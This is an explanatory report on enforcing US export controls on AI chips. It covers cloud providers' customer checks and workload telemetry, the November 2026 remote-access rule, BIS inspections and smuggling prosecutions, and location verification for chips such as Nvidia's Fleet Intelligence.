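Cloud providers already secure their computing by guarding their buildings, updating the chips' built-in software and keeping customers' systems apart, which also protects the AI models stored there. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to stop opportunistic thieves if the customer is careful too, but not hackers backed by a government. Providers can also keep records of who rented what and for how long, so that investigators can later trace a harmful model to its developer. They can verify that customers are who they claim to be and that their use matches what they declared.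 A provider can enforce the rules by closing an account, or by limiting a customer's use of chips while it asks questions.

Little of this has become US law. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required providers to identify foreign customers and report those who trained a model above the 10^26 threshold. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in early 2024. Even this scheme left American developers to report their own training runs.

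The November 2026 rule, whose legal basis is disputed, covers much less than the four functions. In effect, it makes operators of data centers outside the United States find out which customers have Chinese owners and how much computing those customers can use. It sets no security standard, and it mostly does not address what the customers compute.

### Who does the work

Account managers know the customer's business and are usually the first to hear that the customer wants four times as many chips. They should tell colleagues and let them decide how to respond, since sales staff have the same conflict of interest at a cloud provider as at a server maker.

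Identity and ownership analysts find out who the customer is and who controls it. Providers already collect names, identity documents, bank details, tax numbers, internet addresses and the language set on a user's device. Customers can fake much of this, as Heim and colleagues warn, but faking all of it consistently is hard. If a company registered in Singapore logs in only from Shenzhen, an analyst should ask why. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky clients, which can include paying for an intelligence report on the owners.

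Infrastructure engineers know which chips a customer can access and whether two sites work as one system. Security staff protect customers' models and must also protect the records other teams collect. They are well placed to notice when several accounts seem to belong to the same hidden customer. Lawyers decide whether a rental needs a license and what privacy law allows the provider to disclose. They also write the terms of service that let the provider monitor use and cut a customer off.

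Dividing the work this way risks leaving nobody to put the facts together. An analyst may clear a Singaporean start-up because all its shareholders are Singaporean, while the account manager knows that it is training a model for a client in Beijing. One person should be responsible for each large customer's file and have the authority to stop the rental.

### What engineers can see

A provider's engineers can learn a lot without opening a customer's files. The table draws mostly on findings by Heim and colleagues, who reviewed providers' privacy policies and interviewed six companies.

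| Information | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Bills: type of chip, number, hours | The most computing the customer can have used | Silent on the purpose |
| Traffic between servers | Which chips are working on the same job | Patterns change as developers change their methods |
| Traffic to the internet | Whether a finished model is answering outside users | A private model may have little outside traffic |
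| Power use | Whether chips are busy, and the rhythm of the work | Other work can have a similar rhythm |
| Readings from the chips, such as memory use | How hard each chip is working, and probably on what kind of job | Only some providers collect them |
| Code, data and settings | Exactly what the customer is doing | Providers normally don't look at these |

Bills are the best place to start because customers can hardly alter them. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. At the chip's full 16-bit speed, the most it could do is

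10,000 × (2.6 × 10^6) × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations

The customer can't have trained a model with 10^26 operations on this rental, even by using 8-bit numbers, which would double the total. But engineers can't tell from the bill whether the training passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. If the chips ran at 30 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed, the total was about 7.7 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. At 40 percent, it was just over. To find out, engineers would need readings of how much of the chips' capacity was used.

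### Telling training from other work

During a large training run, chips alternate about once a second between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for finding this pattern in the electricity use of a whole data center. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases, and it needs a meter that takes only two readings a second.

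Those figures are for five-minute observations. A day has 288 of them, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a data center that was only running finished models. A provider would do better to wait to see whether the signal lasts.

The data were also simulated, and the main job took 90 percent of the power available for AI work. A cloud data center with dozens of customers would give a much weaker signal, so the provider would probably have to meter each large customer's servers separately. The method can also mistake other work with a similar cycle for training.

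Measuring a single chip gives more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a probe that measured the current drawn by one H200 chip ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. This is strong evidence that these workloads draw current differently, but no provider is likely to fit such a probe to each of 10,000 chips.

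The readings that Nvidia chips already produce are more practical. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine of these readings to detect training, including temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. None of them reveals the customer's code or data. Across 1,404 test runs on nine kinds of chip, their software distinguished training from other jobs with 98.2 percent accuracy. It caught 98.9 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other jobs.

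A false-alarm rate of 3 percent is a bigger problem than it sounds, because most jobs aren't training. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training runs. The software would catch nearly all 20, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 980:

980 × 0.0306 ≈ 30

Three in five alarms would then be false. Discussing earlier research, Heim and colleagues similarly say that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each alarm leads to a report to a regulator. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, comparing this with the readings, and investigating when the two disagree. That seems right to me as a rule for staff, who would question the customer after an alarm and file a report only if the answer was unsatisfactory.

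The tests used machines with at most eight chips, so they don't prove that the software would work on a cluster of thousands. Accuracy also drops somewhat on new kinds of chips, so engineers have to collect new examples for each generation. Customers who disguise their training are much harder to catch, with accuracy between 43 and 87 percent on the most difficult jobs.

Even with the best readings, engineers can't tell which model a customer is training, what data it learns from, who will receive it or what the customer rents elsewhere. A developer could split a training run between two providers so that neither sees a run above a reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record both how fast a customer can compute and the total computation used, in a common format so that records can be compared.

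### Duties under the November 2026 rule

The rule applies to anyone who holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies. The rule covers computing supplied to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes.

Much of the pressure on data centers comes through their suppliers. A company selling advanced chips to a foreign data center must find out how the data center checks its customers, and be able to show BIS that information. If the data center can't or won't provide enough, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. An operator without good records may therefore be unable to buy chips, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*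 (2026) concludes that customer checks are "effectively mandatory" for data centers.

The checks have to cover direct and indirect ownership or control. Holland & Knight reads this as going beyond ownership, so an analyst who checks only the list of shareholders may miss an investor who has a small stake but can appoint most of the directors. National Law Review explains that BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

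The rule also covers a customer with no Chinese owners if the data center knows that the customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. This won't appear in any company register, so account managers have to ask about it and lawyers should put the answer in the contract.

Suppliers that ship chips without a license must now warn the recipient that a later change of use may need one. They must also keep a record of the warning, which will make it hard for an operator to claim ignorance.

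Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies must have the license by February 17, 2027, when the 90-day transition ends. Those without it will face future export restrictions, even if their application is pending. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025. At that pace, an operator that applies after December 17 will miss the deadline. New and disputed cases will probably take longer.

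The special license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The supplier has to report these exempt shipments to BIS by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review (2026), each report names the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users, and gives the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company files the report only if it is also the exporter, but its staff will have to supply many of the details. The 12 million TPP limit still applies to the company despite the exemption.

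### An example with two sites

Suppose a cloud company has two data centers in Malaysia that share work over a network. A customer with a Chinese parent rents 400 H100s at one and 500 at the other. Using the H100's exact TPP of 15,832, the totals are

400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800

500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000

6,332,800 + 7,916,000 = 14,248,800

Each site is well under the limit of 12 million, but the rule adds linked sites together, and their total of about 14.2 million is over it. The manager of either site would see nothing wrong. To catch the problem, an analyst has to identify the Chinese parent, an engineer has to recognize that the sites are linked, and somebody has to add the two rentals.

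The company could apply for a license or reduce the customer to 757 chips, the most that fits under the limit. It could also separate the sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing they supply to Chinese customers apart from the rest. The separation would have to be digital as well as physical, because the rule counts both kinds of link.

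The rule refers to "companies" in the plural, so the safest reading is that all Chinese-owned customers count toward the same limit. If this customer kept 757 chips and another Chinese-owned company rented one H100, the total would exceed the limit again. Engineers should keep a running total in TPP and set the system that assigns chips to reject any request that would push the total over the limit. Counting chips wouldn't work because one B200 uses more than twice as much of the limit as one H100.

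A smaller rental can also be a problem, because BIS claims that its 2023 rule covers any data center where a Chinese company rents more than half of the computing. If the first site had only 700 H100s, the customer's 400 would be 57 percent of them.

### Privacy, cost and conflicts of interest

Heim and colleagues point out that oversight limited to industrial-scale computing raises fewer privacy difficulties, because privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals, not companies. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have gone further by making providers identify all their foreign customers, and critics called it intrusive and ineffective. The November rule has some of the same weakness, because the operator of a foreign data center has to know whether any of its customers, including small ones, have Chinese owners. But the rule doesn't require anyone to read customers'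 files.

Trade secrets are harder to protect. Detailed readings from the chips might reveal something about how a developer trains its models. Providers can reduce this risk by keeping the readings to themselves and reporting only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The November rule creates another risk, since information about a data center's customers may pass to a chip supplier that also does business with their competitors. Lawyers can try to share the results of the checks without naming the customers, but a supplier that BIS may hold responsible will probably want more detail.

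Small providers have a fair complaint about cost. The largest providers already have compliance departments and collect most of the data for billing and maintenance. A provider with 700 H100s and no linked sites can't exceed the 12 million limit even if it rents every chip to Chinese companies, yet its suppliers will still ask for ownership records. Small providers could share the cost of ownership searches, but they would still pay more per customer than Amazon or Microsoft.

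Strict rules may also drive customers to countries without them. The November rule partly prevents this because it applies to American-controlled chips in any foreign country, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The rule doesn't cover data centers with Chinese chips or those inside the United States, so Chinese companies can still use them. To broaden oversight, Heim and colleagues suggest selling advanced chips only to countries that adopt common standards, though they warn that this could hurt the American chip industry.

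The most serious objection is that some providers would be checking themselves. Google trains its own models in its own data centers, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. If such a provider found that its own or its partner's training run broke a rule, the provider would gain from hiding it. This matters less for the November rule, which covers Chinese customers, than for any future law on large domestic training runs.

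Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use of computing like a customer's and add outside scrutiny, such as spot checks and protection for whistleblowers. A power meter on the building's supply cable could also help, because an outsider can install it and secure it against tampering. Kimpson and colleagues designed their method for this situation, where nobody has to trust the operator.

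## Inspecting sites and investigating diversion

If a seller or cloud provider misses or hides diverted chips, government officials have to find them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Only 54 took place before shipment. BIS does these early checks while it considers a license application, so before chips shipped, officials had no occasion to visit a buyer that didn't need a license.

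### Choosing the sites

A BIS analyst decides which buyers to check after searching shipping records, license files and intelligence reports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how eight analysts did this in fiscal 2022 and 2023 for goods that might end up in Russia or Belarus. BIS had written targeting guidelines, but most of the analysts didn't say whether they used them, and one wasn't familiar with them. One analyst searched the past 12 months of shipments, while another went back five years. The analysts went through millions of records largely by hand, using spreadsheets.

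Analysts looking for AI chips can use the same power check as sellers, which is whether a buyer has enough data center capacity to run its servers. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies the alleged front company in the Supermicro case as OBON, of Bangkok. US officials say OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data center space that its servers would have needed. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag. That may be a reasonable defense of the sale, but an analyst can request a site visit on much less evidence than a seller would need to refuse an order.

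Intelligence agencies can supply names that would not appear in any shipping record, for instance by intercepting messages between brokers. But the CIA has no police or subpoena powers, and an agency may not want prosecutors to use its evidence in court if that would expose a source. Investigators then have to prove the same facts another way. Analysts told the auditors that other BIS offices gave them names for intelligence-related checks, and BIS confirmed that it had no written procedure for this. Some new analysts lacked the clearance to search certain export systems, so they worked from spreadsheets colleagues had prepared.

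### Visiting the buyer

The visit is usually made by an export control officer, a BIS special agent based at a US embassy or consulate. These officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the buyer's cooperation and often the host government's. BIS notifies the buyer, the host government or both beforehand, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

After the visit, the officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the goods are there and the buyer is using them as declared. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of diversion or another violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused entry or had no office at the address. A supervisor in BIS makes the final decision.

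If a buyer refuses a visit, BIS can put the company on its *Unverified List*, and sellers then can't use exemptions from licensing to supply it.

In June 2025 BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the agency had 12 export control officers abroad, as Axios reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page lists 11, plus an analyst in Ottawa, and BIS gave the auditors the same count. Kessler probably included the analyst. Officers abroad carried out about 88 percent of the fiscal 2025 checks, so with 12 posts the average is

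1,840 × 0.88 ÷ 12 ≈ 135 checks per officer

With 11 officers, the average is about 147 checks per officer a year, or nearly three a week. These checks cover every kind of product that BIS controls, and the officers also have to write reports and work with local companies and governments.

Two of the officers are in Beijing and two in Frankfurt, but only one is in Singapore, and that office also handles Malaysia and Australia. Dozens of countries have no officer assigned to them, according to a bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). BIS is trying to expand. In 2025 Kessler planned for 30 officers, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports a later request for 40 more. The Commerce Department's *Regional Criminal Investigator (Export Control) Officer Job* (2026) advertised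 posts in Paris, Panama City, Riyadh, Johannesburg and Seoul, but none in Southeast Asia, through which much of the known chip smuggling has passed.

### What a sample of visits can find

Officers can't visit every data center, but a sample can still be useful. Suppose 5 of 100 data centers have diverted chips and officers inspect 20 at random. The first offender has an 80-in-100 chance of escaping a visit. If it escapes, the second has a 79-in-99 chance, and so on. The chance that all five escape is

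80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

Officers therefore have about a 68 percent chance of visiting at least one offender. If they recognize diversion whenever they visit an offender, this is also their chance of catching one. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Situation | Chance of catching at least one offender |
|---|---|
| 20 random visits, 5 offenders | 68% |
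| 10 visits | 42% |
| 40 visits | 93% |
| Only 1 offender | 20% |
| Each offender has an even chance of fooling the officer | 41% |
| Analysts narrow the list to 40 sites that include all 5 offenders | 98% |

Good leads help even more than doubling the number of visits. Using inspectors who are easily fooled does about as much harm as halving the number of visits. The 68 percent chance of reaching at least one offender is also less impressive than it sounds, because 20 random visits reach only one of the five on average. The other four keep operating unless the first leads investigators to them.

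Unlike targeted visits, random visits show how common diversion is. BIS told the auditors that almost 20 percent of its checks related to Russia and Belarus had results other than favorable, and took this as proof that the checks worked. But analysts had picked those buyers because they looked risky, so the figure doesn't apply to buyers in general. Of the 132 checks with these results, 94 were unverified, meaning the officer couldn't establish what had happened.

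Officers can also test a random sample of the servers at a site. If a tenth of the servers in a large data center are fakes, testing 30 gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96). This works only if the test can tell a fake server from a real one.

### The dummy servers

In December 2025 the Commerce Department was due to inspect servers that the front company in the Supermicro case had bought. Prosecutors say the contractor Ting-Wei Sun and another broker prepared by unpacking non-working replicas in a rented warehouse. They used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers, then put the replicas in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

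The defendants had allegedly used some of the same replicas to deceive Supermicro's own auditors that August. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that they arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases showing that the buyer had enough data center space.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment also accuses him of lying to a Commerce officer during the inspection. The charges against the other two defendants are still allegations.

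An officer who only compares stickers with a list could approve a warehouse full of replicas. It would be much safer to have the buyer switch on some of the servers and read the chips' serial numbers through software. If the buyer objects that the servers are still in storage, the officer could ask to come back when they are running. Even a perfect inspection would have come too late to stop the largest shipments in the indictment, $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China seven months earlier, in April and May.

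### A tip about a New Jersey warehouse

Investigators had more success in a case they called Operation Gatekeeper. In *Criminal Complaint*, BIS special agent Tyler Fox (2025) describes in detail how they found the chips.

On May 10, 2025, agents who were already investigating a suspected smuggling network interviewed a representative of an American logistics company. The company stored and forwarded pallets for a Chinese firm, whose orders typically gave the pallets' size and weight but not their contents. The representative had watched visiting "engineers" open one shipment and seen Nvidia's name on the goods. Fourteen pallets were waiting in a New Jersey warehouse, and another 26 were on the way.

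Two days later, a Mandarin-speaking undercover agent spent about an hour there. He watched two engineers cover Nvidia's labels with labels from "SANDKYAN", a brand that apparently doesn't exist. When he asked why, one of them said it was for "export purposes". By the next day, the boxes had new labels describing the contents as adapters, and agents took the chips away.

Agents also searched the export declarations of the shipping company that was supposed to receive the pallets next. Since March it had been declaring adapters bound for an air freight facility near Toronto's airport, and it had left the export classification blank. Agents visited the supposed exporter's address in Colorado and found a shared office where nobody knew the company.

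The people waiting for the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them and offered him $1 million to give them back. They gave him the names of six inspectors, who came to check the goods. The buyers then sent the money to a bank account set up by the government. When three trucks arrived the next morning, BIS agents detained the shipment, worth about $30 million. It included 91 circuit boards with eight H200 chips each. A member of the group's chat told the others to "dissolve this group chat", but investigators obtained the messages.

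Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston businessman whose chips had passed through the same logistics company, pleaded guilty in October 2025, as did his own company. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, with more than $50 million in funding from China. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, whom they accuse of organizing the six inspectors, and Fanyue Gong, whose workers allegedly changed the labels. Both pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

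The undercover work depended on a company that was willing to talk, and the chips were still in the United States, where agents could detain them. Odd export declarations had accumulated for two months, but agents seem to have searched them only after the interview. Software could flag a company that repeatedly ships "adapters" with no classification. The auditors found that BIS's systems for choosing end-use checks couldn't produce such alerts, and BIS says it is working on better tools as funding allows.

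### Charges, fines and the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its special agents work from nine field offices and 18 smaller posts in the United States. They can detain suspicious exports and, with a warrant, search offices and phones. In August 2025, investigators searched the California office of ALX Solutions. The Justice Department says that phones belonging to the defendants in the case contained messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia.

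Prosecutors then decide whether to bring charges. To convict someone of breaking the export rules, they must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person did so willfully, so false labels and private messages are important evidence. The maximum sentence is 20 years, but sentences can be far shorter. In June 2026, a defendant in a California AI chip case received a year and a day (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). BIS can impose a civil fine without proving intent.

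The committee that decides additions to the Entity List can add a company if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company is acting against US security or foreign policy interests or is likely to. This requires less evidence than a jury would need. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote, as does Treasury where appropriate. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

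A listing can therefore come long before a conviction, and it is effective even against a foreign company that American courts can't reach. The owners may start again under another name, so the committee has to keep adding companies.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

American agents can't search a warehouse in another country on their own authority. They have to ask local officials, who enforce local law.

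Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but its police can investigate anyone who lies to a supplier there. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the servers would end up. Singapore Customs can also stop exports that need a permit under Singapore's own strategic goods law. But a buyer who deceives nobody in Singapore and exports nothing on its control list may break American rules without committing a crime there.

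Malaysia has gone further. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips or move them through the country, so its authorities can act against an unlicensed shipment without proving that anyone deceived the supplier. That power might have helped in the case of Greg Lui, whom US authorities arrested in October 2026. He is accused of sending more than $300 million worth of restricted chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. However, a permit requirement won't stop chips shipped in a box labeled "adapters" unless a customs officer has a reason to open it.

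Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic high-tech goods, and its prosecutors can charge people who evade this requirement. In September 2026 they indicted nine people over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, Tom's Hardware reports. Taiwan's help is especially valuable because servers often pass through the island. In the Supermicro case, many went from the United States to the company's Taiwanese facilities and then to the buyer in Southeast Asia.

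### Findings that led nowhere

Analysts do not always follow up when a check finds a problem. BIS's guidelines require them to open an investigative lead after an unfavorable check, but the auditors found no lead for 7 of the 38 unfavorable checks on goods that might reach Russia or Belarus. Analysts also have to put the parties in unverified checks on an internal watch list, so that licensing staff examine their applications more closely. In 15 of 94 cases they never did, in another 19 they did so only after the auditors asked, and one addition took 706 days.

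In one of these checks, a company that was supposedly in Hong Kong had no office there and didn't respond to BIS. The officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. BIS attributed such failures to heavy workloads and staff turnover. It accepted four of the auditors' six recommendations but refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would encourage staff to rush. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for these checks.

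These failures date from the Biden administration, but former officials accuse the current leaders of more deliberate failures. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, from November 2026, a former employee says that enforcement officers found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips, and that Commerce's leaders took no action. CBS interviewed four former officials, all anonymous, but attributes this claim to only one. The article doesn't identify the sites, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence was.

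The former officials' complaint about the Entity List is easier to check. According to the Federal Register, the government added no one to the list between October 9, 2025, and the CBS article more than 13 months later. The last gap of a year or more was in 2008. Megaspeed's listing in November 2026 appears to have ended the halt. For comparison, BIS added 465 entries in 2023, according to Senator Warren's July letter to Lutnick and Kessler (Senate Banking Committee). The letter also cites a Reuters report that the government had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks.

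There can be good reasons to leave a suspicious company off the list. Prosecutors may not want to alert it while they gather evidence, and BIS can restrict sales privately by writing to the supplier. But these reasons apply to individual companies, and they are unlikely to have applied to every candidate for more than a year.

Trade policy is a more likely explanation. In November 2025, a month after the last additions to the Entity List, BIS suspended for a year a rule that extended the list's restrictions to companies partly owned by listed ones. Lutnick's reported fear of a trade war also fits. But concern about China doesn't fully explain why BIS listed nobody from other countries. Another explanation, from the former officials, is that Kessler insisted on personally reviewing not just licenses but even minor decisions.

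The Commerce Department didn't respond to CBS's request for comment. But in its annual report, BIS describes its enforcement as "far stronger in 2025 than 2024". It cites 142 additions to the Entity List, all made before the halt, and penalties that rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
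| Indictments | 112 | 162 |

The increase is real, but a few large cases can dominate such totals. Without the $95 million civil penalty in the Cadence case, the civil total for 2025 would have been about $13 million, not much more than in 2024. The auditors also noted that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, so one year's penalties partly reflect work done under earlier leaders.

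Indictments rose by 45 percent, which is better evidence that enforcement increased across many cases. But these figures cover all of BIS's criminal work, and the convictions in its fiscal 2025 report include people who smuggled guns to Mexico, so they don't show how many chip smugglers BIS caught. Larger fines also don't replace new listings, because a front company in Southeast Asia with no staff or money in the United States can ignore a fine and keep ordering chips until BIS tells sellers to stop.

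## Building and testing checks on chips

An officer who inspects a data center learns where its chips are on that day. Engineers want to check every day without a visit, by having each chip prove its identity and rough location. The replicas in the Supermicro case had genuine serial number stickers, but they would have failed such a check because they had no working chips to respond to it.

### How a location check works

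GPS doesn't suit data centers because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls, as Transformer explains. The leading alternative measures how quickly a chip replies to a *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that its manufacturer built in and sends it back. The server times the reply and checks the signature to confirm which chip sent it. It uses a new number each time so that nobody can reuse an old reply.

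Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km. It is usually much closer, because the chip and the network equipment take up some of that time. Radio signals travel about 50 percent faster than signals in fiber, so a cautious official might allow for a distance of up to 1,500 km.

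A recent case shows how this could help. Servers with Blackwell chips reportedly turned up in Shanghai, and on November 30, 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shanghai would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur over fiber, while a chip in a local data center could answer in a few.

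A slow reply doesn't show where a chip is, however. A reply that takes 38 milliseconds might come from Shanghai, or from a building across town with a busy network or an indirect cable route. A dishonest owner can also delay replies on purpose, but this only widens the area where the chip could be. Officials can therefore use a fast reply to rule out China, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate further.

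The method works better in places far from China, such as Malaysia, where there is a comfortable margin for network delays. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark server there would need a reply from a chip within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China, and ordinary network equipment could use up much of that time.

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the idea to Apple's Find My service. A lost phone can report a point on a map, but the delay in a chip's reply to one server shows only that the chip is somewhere within a circle around that server. Replies to several servers narrow the area, because the chip has to be inside every circle.

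### The engineers and officials it takes

Chip architects decide where the secret key is stored and what can access it. Changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, so it helps that Nvidia already builds a suitable key into the H100. Firmware engineers write the low-level software that signs the reply and make sure the chip runs only approved versions. The think tank IAPS estimates that this work could take as little as six months.

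Cryptographers have to keep the key from leaving the chip. The delay in a reply limits only how far away the device holding the key can be, so if someone copied the key, a computer in Kuala Lumpur could reply in place of a chip in Shanghai. Cryptographers also need a plan for replacing the signature method if someone breaks it. Ansari notes that if the method is fixed in the circuits, the only remedy may be new hardware.

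Network engineers place and run the landmark servers. They should test each chip several times and use the fastest reply, since congestion can only slow a signal. Estimates of how many servers they need vary widely. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, assuming several dozen servers. IAPS's other estimate allowed for at least 100 servers at $25,000 a year each, and at that price even 40 would cost $1 million a year. The true cost may be lower, because a demonstration on H100s used Google's existing cloud servers. Either way, cost is a weak reason not to build the system.

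Independent testers should attack the design before its release. Researchers repeatedly found ways into Intel's SGX, a secure area on ordinary processors, after Intel had sold it to customers. The H100's security features protect cloud customers from one another, but according to a RAND report that Ansari cites, they don't protect the chip itself from physical attack. A smuggler owns the chip and can spend months attacking it, so testers need the same access and time.

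Checks on chips don't need to be perfectly secure. In Ansari's view, cheating should cost companies more than complying, and a government that tampers with its chips should leave evidence behind. Even a well-equipped state can't economically open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. A flaw that attackers could exploit remotely on every chip would be far worse than this kind of physical tampering, so testers should look for such flaws first.

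Export rules also cover chips from AMD and other companies, so standards staff need to agree on a common format for responses, how often chips must respond and how much delay is acceptable. Without a common format, BIS would have to learn a different system for each manufacturer.

Officials then have to decide how to respond to an alarm. If 100,000 chips were each checked once a day and one check in 1,000 failed because of network trouble, there would be 36,500 false alarms a year. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks of all kinds in fiscal 2025. Many alarms would come from the same few sites, but officials would still need cheaper steps before a visit, such as repeating the test and asking the operator to explain. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using delay checks first, then video or on-site inspections if something looks wrong. Video costs less than a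 visit, but a dishonest operator could stage it or generate it with AI.

BIS may not get staff to follow up alarms. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require about 10 more employees at BIS, at an average cost of $240,000 a year each. They would write regulations, process licenses, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, but the estimate doesn't include anyone to follow up alarms.

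### What Fleet Intelligence can do

Nvidia introduced its own system, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install a small program on their servers to collect readings such as temperature, power use and network delay. The chip signs the readings with its built-in key, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*. Nvidia planned to support Blackwell chips first and was looking at ways to add the older Hopper and Ampere generations, which include the H100 and A100, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

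Using the software was voluntary at first. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, so that BIS can audit their chips. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be.

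The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a small number for a worldwide system, since Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 by Bloomberg's count.

Accounts differ on what Nvidia can see. TechCrunch, quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, reported that Fleet Intelligence "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" and can't identify smuggled stock by itself. But World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* reports that the program sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, where customers can produce evidence of compliance. Both could be true if Nvidia runs the service but doesn't routinely look at each customer's results. If so, BIS should ask who gets an alert when a chip responds from the wrong country or stops responding.

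Fleet Intelligence also monitors only the chips that run it. A customer who bought 10,000 chips and sent 2,000 to China could install it on the other 8,000 and pass every check. To detect the missing 2,000, someone has to compare the chips that report with a list of those sold. IAPS therefore recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry.

### Nvidia's public and private statements

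Nvidia has had to reassure two governments that want opposite things. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over the H20 chip, citing unnamed American experts who believed Nvidia could track, locate and remotely disable its chips (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*.

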